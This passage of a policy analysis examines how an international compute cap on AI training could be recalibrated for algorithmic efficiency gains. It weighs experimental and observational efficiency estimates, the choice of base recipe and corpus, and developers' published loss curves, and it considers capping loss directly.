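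Forethought makes a similar correction to the historical record, using figures from the first version of the paper. Between 2017 and 2025, the total gain over an LSTM was 21,400× if training compute grew as it did historically. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain was 155×, almost all of it from the switch to transformers.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, builds on the same experiments. It estimates that learning algorithms have improved by probably less than 10× since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, excluding the transformer and its correct tuning. At that rate, five annual cuts would lower the cap from 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The author reports having no experience training language models. The estimate includes a guessed 2× for techniques that Gundlach and colleagues left out, but it excludes better data and the methods that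 let models handle long texts.

The weakest part of the dense-transformer calculation is the constant 2× gain, since Tian and colleagues found that the gain grows with compute. To check their prediction, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. Because the amount of data was fixed, neither model necessarily had the best split of compute between parameters and data, but the comparison is far larger than anything in the LSTM experiments.

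Forethought also points to a study that estimates a gain of 20× at 10^20 FLOP. A gain of 7× would lower the cap from 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and a gain of 20× would lower it to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than the LSTM schedule reaches in five years. Gundlach and colleagues accept in their revised version that newer ways of scaling the number of experts may depend on compute, but note that these fall outside the period they study.

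A dense base is also vulnerable to inventions that steepen the curve, such as the growing transformer of Chen and colleagues. They also improved the exponent with a much smaller change, which normalises the signal between two blocks of the network and adds back the output of an earlier block. At 10^20 FLOP, the standard transformer needed 1.25 times as much compute to match the modified version. A legal definition of a "dense transformer" would have to cover details this small.

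A newer base is also not always safer than an older one. Against a transformer with the 2020 split, the multiplier of a well-split run triples from 26 to 78 as the run grows from 10^23 FLOP to 4.2 times that size, which would be one year of normal growth. The multiplier against an LSTM grows much more slowly.

### Gains that change between two small models

Sanderson and colleagues tried to sort improvements into those that depend on compute and those that don't. They trained small versions, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, and measured how many training steps each variant needed to match the standard version.

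Two techniques classed as compute-dependent did worse than the standard version in the smaller model. Multi-query attention, in which the parts of the attention mechanism share some of their data to save memory, had a gain of 0.67×. Sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones, had a gain of 0.52×. A regulator who tested only the smaller model would have dismissed both, but in the larger model they came close to break-even, at 0.93× and 0.96×.

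The supposedly compute-independent group is more troubling for a regulator. Layer normalisation, a newer way of encoding word order and a faster implementation of attention together gave a gain of 3.48× in the smaller model but only 1.80× in the larger one, which is little more than twice the size. Adjusting a cap of 10^25 FLOP for these gains would lower it to 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP using the smaller model's result, or 5.6 × 10^24 using the larger model's.

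This is weak evidence for a trend because the experiment covered only two model sizes and stopped every run after 50,000 steps, although the full-size model needs about 600,000 to converge. One result also conflicts with the paper's own method. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a clearly lower loss than the standard version, 3.42 against 3.54. It must therefore have matched the standard version's final loss before the end of training, which should give it a gain above 1. The experiment is better evidence that measurements at this scale are unreliable than that particular gains fade.

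### Whether the corpus belongs to the base

Gundlach and colleagues kept the corpus fixed, which allowed them to compare models by loss. Patel and Han varied both the model recipe and the corpus. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public corpus, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, and a smaller selection at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Every run used the same tokeniser. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

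Patel and Han measured the newer recipes and newer corpora together and found that efficiency rose 1.57× a year, or about 15× from 2019 to 2025, with an error range of about 11× to 20×. Multiplying the separate gains, 3.7× from recipes and 12.0× from corpora, gives 44×, which overstates the combined gain.

They describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. But effects that add in benchmark points don't have to multiply when converted into compute, and here they evidently didn't. The pattern resembles the shortfall in Gundlach and colleagues' component tests.

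| What the 2019 base includes | Gain by 2025 | Cap after recalibration from 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipe only | 3.7× | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Recipe and corpus, gains multiplied | 44× | 2.3 × 10^23 |
| Recipe and corpus, measured together | about 15× | 6.7 × 10^23 |

Including the corpus in the base therefore changes the cap by a factor of four, or by a factor of twelve if the regulator multiplies. These figures apply only up to 10^19 FLOP, six orders of magnitude below the cap in the example.

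The main argument for including the corpus is that a cap is meant to limit what models can do, so it should not matter whether a stronger model comes from cleaner text or a better architecture. The blog post on algorithmic progress reaches a similar view from nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's benchmark performance for about $73, compared with the roughly $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2. The post attributes 6× of this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware, 2.5× to using the hardware better, 5× to learning algorithms and 8× to data. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they also make data the largest part.

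Unlike an old architecture, an old corpus can run out of data. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion, so Patel and Han could just about use it. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs 5.8 trillion and would have to go through the corpus about 640 times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites earlier work in which the benefit of repeating text starts to diminish after around four passes. The performance of a base tied to OpenWebText would probably level off well below what a cap of 10^25 FLOP is supposed to allow. A run of that size would need fewer than two passes over DCLM-Baseline, a more recent public corpus with 3.8 trillion tokens.

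The benefit of a better corpus may also depend on scale. Mohri and colleagues took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2 and 50 percent of it. They trained models for many passes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version. With models of 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than any of the filtered versions. With 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text showed no sign of overtaking most of the filtered versions.

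The data gain in Patel and Han's experiment may shrink with scale, but it probably doesn't disappear at 10^25 FLOP, the cap in the example. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that a full archive of 240 trillion tokens could start to beat one of the standard filters at about 10^30 FLOP, 100,000 times the cap. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which DCLM-Baseline still showed a tenfold gain, though most common web corpora were within a factor of three of one another.

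The choice of test matters more for data than for architecture. In Patel and Han's results, models trained on the Pile, a later corpus that mixes web text with research papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than models trained on OpenWebText. They think this is because their benchmarks mostly test knowledge of ordinary English web prose, and they expect the larger Pile to do better at greater scale. On these benchmarks, moving the base from 2019 to the Pile's year would make later progress look bigger, even though the base would be newer.

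On balance, the base should include the corpus, provided the corpus is large enough to train a model at the cap and regulators test that model on tasks they care about. Including it makes measurement harder and rules out a base from 2019, but leaving it out ignores what may be the larger source of progress.

### How well to tune the base

An agency that trains an old recipe has to decide whether to run it as people did at the time or with everything learned since. Gundlach and colleagues combined the two approaches, keeping many of their LSTM's 2017 settings but training it on a modern amount of data. They also turned off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising a small dataset.

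Turning off dropout in an LSTM with 3.3 million parameters lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, achieving the same improvement by scaling up would take about eight times the compute. That is about as large as the entire gap between the LSTM and the modern transformer at small scale.

More tuning might narrow the gap further. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of SGD, an older optimiser that researchers long considered much worse than Adam for transformers, until a recent study found settings that made it nearly as good. But some of their own choices may have helped the LSTM. The models read passages of only 128 tokens, and Chen and colleagues note that transformers owe their better scaling partly to long contexts. With passages of modern length, the LSTM might have fallen further behind.

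Some old recipes may not work at the scale of a cap. Patel and Han argue that newer model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, since older designs tend to become unstable or run out of memory as they grow. An agency could add modern fixes to keep an old recipe stable at 10^25 FLOP, but it would then be testing a modified recipe instead of the old one.

Running the recipe as people did at the time makes sense for a history of progress, because better tuning was part of that progress, but it is a poor starting point for a cap. Suppose the agency's run of the base recipe needs twice the compute that a competent developer would need with the same recipe. That developer would appear to have a multiplier of 2 without having improved anything, and a regulator who accepted that figure would halve the cap.

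Retuning the base whenever someone finds better settings makes the index understate progress. For example, the better split between model size and data improved old and new transformers alike. An agency that had applied it to its base in 2022 would have measured no progress from it, even though every developer could then train a stronger model with the same number of FLOP. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the agency would have missed a 46-fold gain at 10^25 FLOP.

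The agency should therefore tune the base to the best standard developers can reach on the day the cap is agreed, record its losses at several scales up to the cap, and not retune it afterwards. Any later discovery then counts as progress, even if it would have helped the base too.

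## Efficiency estimates from the record of published models

The experiments in the last section used models far smaller than those a cap would restrict. Published models include much larger ones, and several researchers have used them to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given result is falling. But nobody trains an outdated recipe at modern scale, so anyone using this record has to assume how well the old recipe would have performed at that scale.

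### AlexNet as the base

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) uses AlexNet's accuracy as its base. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label 79.1 percent of the time. Hernandez and Brown calculated how much training compute later systems needed to match that accuracy. OpenAI's summary of the work gives the equivalent of 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP for AlexNet and 6.0 × 10^15 FLOP for EfficientNet, a system from 2019. The compute needed fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months.

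This gain compares models at equal performance, as recalibration requires, and it required no extrapolation. It is still sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30×.

The rate also depends on the base. In translation, the transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute after three years, so the required compute halved every six months. Using ResNet-50, a more accurate image system than AlexNet, as the base, Hernandez and Brown found a tenfold gain in four years, or a halving every 17 months. This was close to the AlexNet result, which reassured them that the level of accuracy might not matter much. However, the compute figures in OpenAI's table for that comparison imply a gain of about 23×, which would put the halving time nearer to a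 year.

Hernandez and Brown then estimated how much effective compute had grown in the largest training runs. Between 2012 and 2018, actual compute in these runs grew 300,000-fold and the efficiency gain at AlexNet's accuracy reached 25×. They multiplied the two to get a 7.5 million-fold increase in effective compute, which they define as the compute needed to scale 2012 models up to 2018 capabilities. This definition requires the efficiency gain at the 2018 models' level of capability, but they measured it at AlexNet's. The gains at these two levels are equal only if the old and new scaling curves are parallel. Hernandez and Brown call the estimate speculative and think 25× is probably too low.

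Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to more than a hundred published image classifiers. They counted years from 2012 and expressed compute as a multiple of AlexNet's, but these choices only set the units. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They also checked how much a fixed accuracy target like Hernandez and Brown's affects the result, but counted only each classifier's first guess.

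| Target accuracy | Halving time (months) | Equivalent gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 | 2.9× |
| 80% | 6.7 | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.4 | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000× |

AlexNet scores about 63 percent on this measure. The halving time varies roughly tenfold across the table, and because the reductions compound, the cap falls by two thirds each year at one extreme and almost disappears at the other. The base in the last row can probably barely reach the target.

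### One trend for hundreds of language models

Ho and colleagues applied the statistical approach to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula and replaced the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially:

N_eff = N · e^(n(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(d(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and n and d are growth rates. A model published after Y₀ therefore performs like a larger model from Y₀ trained on more data. Putting these into the formula gives

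L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−αn(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−βd(Y − Y₀))

Ho and colleagues fitted versions of this equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their perplexity on Penn Treebank and two sets of Wikipedia articles. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute is

C_eff = C · e^((n + d)(Y − Y₀))

and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(n + d) years. In their preferred fit, n is about −0.01 and d about 1.27, which gives a halving time of 6.6 months. Resampling the data gives a median of 6.1 months, and combining all the versions they considered gives 7.5 months, or about 3× a year. Their headline figure is a halving about every eight months.

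The reference year has no effect on any of this. At 3× a year, moving Y₀ from 2012 to 2020 divides every model's effective compute by 3^8, or about 6,600. The constants A and B change to compensate, so the predicted losses stay the same, as do the ratios between models. This is re-referencing, like changing which year of a price index equals 100. A cap of C₀ FLOP agreed in year T, and lowered to keep effective compute constant, would be

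cap in year Y = C₀ · e^(−(n + d)(Y − T))

which doesn't contain Y₀ at all.

Y₀ drops out because α and β are the same in every year. Recipes from 2012 and 2023 then have parallel scaling curves, and the gain between them is the same for small and large runs. The LSTM experiments are evidence against this assumption. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents change over time, and these predicted the loss of held-out models nearly as well, so the data don't settle whether the choice of base affects the index.

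When Ho and colleagues fitted a separate advantage for transformers, they estimated it at 8.4× for a run of 10^22 FLOP, compared with 352× at a similar scale in the LSTM experiments. The two comparisons aren't identical, because the fit also includes other older architectures. But the gap suggests that the parallel curves may hide a transformer advantage that grows with scale. If so, a fit with fixed exponents may count much of that growth as progress over time.

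Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives the total gain of 22,000×, but no direct comparison in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000×. In the direct comparisons Ho and colleagues made, the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a large model from 2019, halved every 11.7 months, and the compute needed to match ALiBi, a more recent model, halved every 16.6 months. Over three years, these rates would lower a cap 8.4-fold and 4.5-fold respectively, compared with 27-fold at 3× a year.

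They preferred the fitted trend partly because direct comparisons depend on the choice of reference model. That dependence is less of a drawback for a cap, since the agreement already specifies which level of performance matters.

### Developers choose their own compute

The model of Ho and colleagues treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examines what happens if they don't. Looking only at the data term, the true relationship is

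ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

where ε is how much better a developer uses data than the trend for that year. The fit leaves out the last term. If developers with better methods also use more data, the fit credits the data with improvements that came from the methods. It then overestimates β and underestimates the rate of progress, which is β_year/β. If better methods let a developer get by with less data, the error goes the other way.

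Whitfill simulated this with the real dataset sizes and publication years but made-up losses, setting the true rate of progress at 45 percent a year. The fitted rate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and quality was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5.

Controlled experiments give a β of about 0.37, while Whitfill cites about 0.04 from Ho and colleagues' fit, so progress may be overstated by a factor of nine. Dividing the logarithmic growth rate by nine turns 3× a year into 1.13× a year. Whitfill says this correction is very rough because the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues think the range of model sizes in their data explains the gap.

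*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports differences of up to 61× in the compute developers need for the same capability. Over the period studied, improvements shared across the industry cut the compute needed by a factor of only 7.5, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. Because developers differ this much, "a 2023 recipe" is not specific enough to be a base. If regulators used an average developer's recipe to translate a level of performance into a compute cap, the most efficient developers could go well beyond that level without exceeding the cap.

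A cap would also make the statistical problem harder. Once it takes effect, the leading developers will probably all train with about the same amount of compute, so new models will provide little evidence about how performance changes with compute near the cap.

### Estimates from prices and benchmarks

Gundlach, who also led the LSTM experiments, worked with Lynch and colleagues on *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measures the price of running models rather than the compute needed to train them. It uses prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and measures performance by scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on practice problems for a mathematics competition. To separate the effect of better methods from other causes, the study includes only models with downloadable weights, which face stronger price competition, and adjusts for cheaper hardware. The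 price of a given score fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year on the science questions (90 percent interval 1.5 to 6.8) and 3.3 a year in mathematics.

The base here is a score, and the rate depends heavily on which score is chosen. Among all models, before the hardware adjustment, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of science scores and 1.7 for the lowest. The 3.2× figure also excludes models that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one. With those models included, the adjusted price of a given science score rose slightly.

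Even an exact figure would be a poor guide to a training cap. A developer can train a small model for longer so that it costs less to run, which lowers the price of using it but not the compute needed to train it.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI review by a contributor to the 2024 language-model paper, gives a rough guess that training-compute efficiency now improves about 10× a year, with an 80 percent range of 2× to 50×. Unlike the earlier, much lower figure of 3×, this guess includes fine-tuning and other training after the main run, although public data on that stage are scarce.

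*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability. According to Epoch AI's review, the paper's main method gives an efficiency gain of 6× a year, and an alternative gives 20×. Direct comparisons between models give about 10×, but individual results range from 2× to 400×.

A direct comparison implicitly takes as its base whichever model first reached a given level of performance, and near the frontier there are few later models to compare it with. In an extreme case given by Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million times a year. A comparison over a longer period is more believable. A small OpenAI model released in 2025 used about as much compute as GPT-3 but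 did much better on a broad knowledge test, which implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

A regulator couldn't use an average of these estimates to recalibrate a cap, because the average has no definite base or performance measure. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, averages the price-based estimate, the language-model trend, the image-recognition trend and the part of the gain in the LSTM experiments that doesn't depend on scale (only about 1.09× a year), and gets about 2.5× a year. That may be reasonable for Tadepalli's purpose, which is to model how quickly AI could speed up its own development.

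### What the trend contains

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes notes that three well-known estimates of the halving time agree closely: 8 months from the language-model trend, 6 months from an informal figure by the head of Anthropic, and 7.5 months from the price-based estimate. Byrnes argues that they measure different things and agree by accident, whereas Epoch AI's review treats agreement between different approaches as a reason to believe in fast progress. Byrnes has the better argument for setting a cap, because a fall in the price of using a model is weak evidence about the compute needed to train one.

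Byrnes thinks the eight-month halving time mostly reflects the estimation method, because the fit counts the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM as new progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar criticism. It compares these estimates to economists' measure of productivity, the growth left after accounting for measured inputs. If past methods helped large runs most, that leftover growth combines the effects of better methods and bigger runs.

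Byrnes also separates several kinds of improvement, which affect a cap differently:

- **Better use of hardware** can make training much cheaper, but much of it doesn't change the number of operations. A cap counted in FLOP needs no adjustment for those savings.
- **Longer contexts** let a model use more of the preceding text. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that these reduced loss by 10 to 60 percent as much as all algorithmic progress did, so the base needs a fixed context length.
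- **Better data**, including text written by larger models, can lower the compute needed for a given score. Byrnes thinks this explains most of the fall in the price of using models.
- **New abilities**, such as working through a problem at length before answering, don't translate neatly into efficiency. An old base might not match them with any amount of compute.

Epoch AI's review also gives data and scale a large role. At 10× a year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would imply a millionfold gain. The author doubts that changes in architecture could explain a gain that large, but isn't sure that data and scale can account for all of it either.

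*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that progress might slow less under a cap than Forethought's argument implies, because researchers with limited compute might put more effort into improving small runs, as university labs already do. The record can't show how large that response would be, because the leading developers have never worked under a cap.

### Turning a rate into a cap

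The table shows what a cap of 10^24 FLOP would be after three years if regulators lowered it annually at each estimated rate. It includes the image-recognition estimates for comparison, although they are unsuitable for language models.

| Estimate | Implicit base | Performance measure | Period | Gain per year | Cap after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | Top-five accuracy on ImageNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 2.1 × 10^23 |
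| Erdil and Besiroglu | Typical recipe of any year | First-guess accuracy on ImageNet | From 2012 | 2.5× | 6.3 × 10^22 |
| Ho and colleagues | Typical recipe of any year | Perplexity on three texts | 2012–2023 | 3× | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| The same, with Whitfill's rough correction | Typical recipe of any year | Perplexity on three texts | 2012–2023 | 1.13× | 6.9 × 10^23 |
| Gundlach and colleagues (prices) | A fixed test score | Science and mathematics tests | 2024–2025 | 3× | 3.7 × 10^22 |
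| Epoch AI | First model to reach a given level | Mostly combined benchmarks | Current rate in 2026 | 10× | 1.0 × 10^21 |
| Byrnes, learning algorithms only | Well-tuned transformer of 2018 | Mainly loss | 2018–2026 | 1.3× | 4.6 × 10^23 |

If efficiency improves 3× a year, the cap falls 27-fold over three years. At 10× a year it falls 1,000-fold, which makes it 37 times lower than at 3×. Running at their rated speed, about 195 A100s would reach the cap in a week at the 3× rate, and about five would at the 10× rate. At 50× a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, a single A100 would reach it in about seven hours.

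Some of this spread comes from different bases and performance measures, and better data on the same models wouldn't remove that part. Regulators therefore shouldn't treat the spread as ordinary measurement error and pick a rate in the middle.

The record of published models is more useful for checking what a historical recipe was. The last section used the 2020 advice on splitting compute between parameters and tokens as a possible base. Google's PaLM, from 2022, shows how far practice had moved from that advice. It had 540 billion parameters and about 1.4 training tokens per parameter, for a total of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. For the same compute, the 2020 formula would have recommended about 2.3 trillion parameters and 0.08 tokens per parameter. The formula from the last section gives a gain of about 26× from the later split at that compute, whereas Ho and colleagues, using a different calculation,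 estimate 1.6× for models of PaLM's size. A base described as "a 2020 transformer" should use a split that developers actually used.

Regulators can also use published models to estimate how much compute later developers needed to match a particular level of performance. This works best for a cap well below the frontier. Developers passed 10^24 FLOP years ago, so regulators can compare many models around that level. They would at first have almost no models to compare for a cap set at the frontier.

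The record can't show how an old recipe would perform at a scale where nobody has trained it. Regulators therefore can't use it to determine whether an LSTM, a 2017 transformer and a 2023 recipe would all lead to the same cap. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the method themselves. For a cap, researchers would choose a well-documented recipe from the record and train it at several scales, up to the cap.

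## Developers' loss measurements and the proposal to cap loss directly

Outside researchers can't easily train models with old recipes at the scale of a cap, but the leading developers have records of their own large runs. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published part of those records, giving the loss of successive models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A regulator who wants to recalibrate a cap with these figures still has to supply a base.

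### Two series on two scales

OpenAI published its series on 22 November. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, it runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and includes an unreleased internal model. OpenAI measured all 13 models on the same held-out code. Cotra and Denain, of the nonprofit evaluator METR, plotted loss against release date and fitted a line with one bend, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR acknowledges in its update that other ways of fitting the trend put the later rate of decline at four to ten times the earlier one.

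Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and the leader of the 2020 study of scaling laws, responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. It gives a series of loss measurements that starts with Claude 1, from 2023, and ends with three internal models from August, September and November 2026. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's loss. One reason may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

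The two graphs can't be used to tell which company's models predict text better, because each company measures loss on its own data in its own units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the curves are comparable for this reason. Part of the difference comes from the tokeniser. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 900. The average loss is 0.90 if the tokeniser splits the file into 1,000 tokens, but 0.72 if it splits the file into 1,250. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference, and OpenAI researchers replied that such an adjustment would not be hard.

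Even OpenAI's own losses may not all be on the same scale. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) warns that the graph may not correct for GPT-4o's new tokeniser. That tokeniser has about twice the vocabulary of the old one, so it tends to split text into fewer tokens, each harder to predict. Without a correction, the graph would understate progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the later acceleration look larger.

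The held-out dataset is also small, as OpenAI admits. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend is an artefact, partly because newer models train more heavily on code and OpenAI tests them on code. There is some evidence that this doesn't matter much. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 downloadable models on web text, code and miscellaneous data, and found that the three losses correlate strongly.

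gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation for the bend: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and spare compute within a few months. The losses fit this account, since they barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If it is right, a regulator shouldn't extrapolate either slope, because the first reflects a stall and the second a catch-up.

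### Turning a fall in loss into compute

METR's fit gives a change in loss per year, which is not yet an amount of compute. To convert it, a regulator needs a base with a scaling curve measured on the same code. Suppose that one year's fall takes the loss from 0.90, close to GPT-4o's, to 0.744. Suppose also that the base has an irreducible loss of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.10. The reducible loss then drops from 0.400 to 0.244, and effective compute grows by a factor of

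(0.400 / 0.244)^(1/0.10) ≈ 140

The irreducible loss and the exponent are both assumptions, and the answer changes a great deal with each.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Growth with exponent 0.10 | Growth with exponent 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20× | 7× |
| 0.5 | 140× | 27× |
| 0.6 | 1,540× | 133× |

Choosing a row and a column amounts to choosing a base, and the published losses don't show which base is right. Gundlach and colleagues found an irreducible loss of about 1.9, but it can't be used here because it applies to web text, and OpenAI's models are already far below it on code. Pachocki expects future models to reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. If so, the irreducible loss must be lower than that, but all three rows meet this condition.

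In the first two rows, an error of 0.01 in the lower loss would change the result by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. The choice of trend line matters even more. If loss was falling by 0.022 a year earlier on, METR's range of four to ten times as fast means it later fell by 0.088 to 0.22 a year. With an irreducible loss of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.10, that range corresponds to growth in effective compute of 12× to about 2,900×.

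All these figures combine the effects of better recipes and bigger runs, and a regulator should offset only the effect of better recipes. If OpenAI's runs grew 4.2-fold over the year, the historical rate that Gundlach and colleagues use, the first two rows of the table would imply an efficiency gain of between 1.8× and 33×. If that gain is independent of scale, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would fall to 5.6 × 10^24 for the smallest gain and 3.0 × 10^23 for the largest.

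Developers usually keep the size of their training runs secret, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stated on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and some used far less compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that McCandlish credits better algorithms with many of the recent gains. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure also covers post-training. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

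McCandlish's statement suggests that better recipes explain a good part of the fall in Anthropic's loss. But an upper limit for a group of models doesn't show how much compute grew from one model to the next, so nobody can turn it into an efficiency multiplier.

Recalibration requires knowing how much compute the new recipe would have needed to reach the old loss of 0.90. Even exact compute figures for every model would not be enough to work this out, because each model in the two series provides only one data point, the loss its recipe reached at full size. The companies may well have this figure, since developers often test a recipe on smaller runs before a large one. Regulators should ask for the results of those smaller runs as well as the headline losses.

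### Measuring each generation against the last

Inside a company, the natural base is the previous recipe. Davidson (2026), who led the 2023 study of gains without retraining, has guessed how companies make the comparison. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. From the 2025 scaling curve, the company calculates that the old recipe would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, a gain of about 3× (10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25). Davidson suspects that rumours of tenfold efficiency gains a year come from calculations like this one.

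Some of that gain may exist only at the larger scale. To exclude that part, Davidson would test the 2026 recipe at the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 recipe needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the resulting model, the gain at the old scale would be 2.5×.

The two figures are close because compute only tripled between the generations. Over a longer period the gap can be much wider. In another of Davidson's invented examples, the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones is 1.1× at 10^20 FLOP and 4× at 10^25 FLOP. If the base is replaced every generation, this growth stops inflating the multiplier once the old and new recipes are both mixture-of-experts models, because the advantage they share cancels out.

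Under a binding cap, the new model can't be larger than the old one, so the company would get the 2.5× figure directly. That figure is still a gain at equal compute, but recalibration requires the gain at equal performance. On power laws that fit Davidson's numbers, the equal-performance gain at 10^25 FLOP is only about 2.1×, so the right cap for the 2026 recipe is about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing 10^25 by 2.5 would give 4.0 × 10^24, and dividing it by the company's original figure (3.3 before rounding) would give 3.0 × 10^24.

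These differences compound. If three generations in a row followed the same pattern at each new cap, the correct cap would be 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator who divided by 2.5 each time would set it at 6.4 × 10^23, and one who divided by 3.3 would set it at 2.7 × 10^23.

Replacing the base every generation can also make a regulator's delays harder to detect. Suppose two new recipes appear in succession, each halving the compute needed at every scale, and the regulator fails to lower the cap after the first. The second recipe has a multiplier of 2 against its predecessor, so the regulator cuts the cap from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The correct cap is 2.5 × 10^24, because the parties agreed on the loss that the original recipe reached. Later comparisons between neighbouring generations would not reveal the missed cut. Regulators can avoid this by recording the original loss and checking every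 new recipe against it.

### A limit on loss itself

The parties could also cap loss directly in the agreement, without converting it to compute. Pachocki proposes something similar, in which developers promise not to cross common limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

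A cap set at a fixed level of loss allows the same training runs whichever base recipe is used, so it needs no base recipe. It also needs no recalibration when pretraining improves.

A loss limit needs a fixed test set, and test sets can also become outdated. If the test text leaks into training data, models will predict it better without becoming more capable, so they will reach the limit too early. OpenAI's private codebase is also unlikely to become a common standard, because competitors would have to submit their models to OpenAI or OpenAI would have to share its code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could build a shared dataset fairly easily. All three write for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

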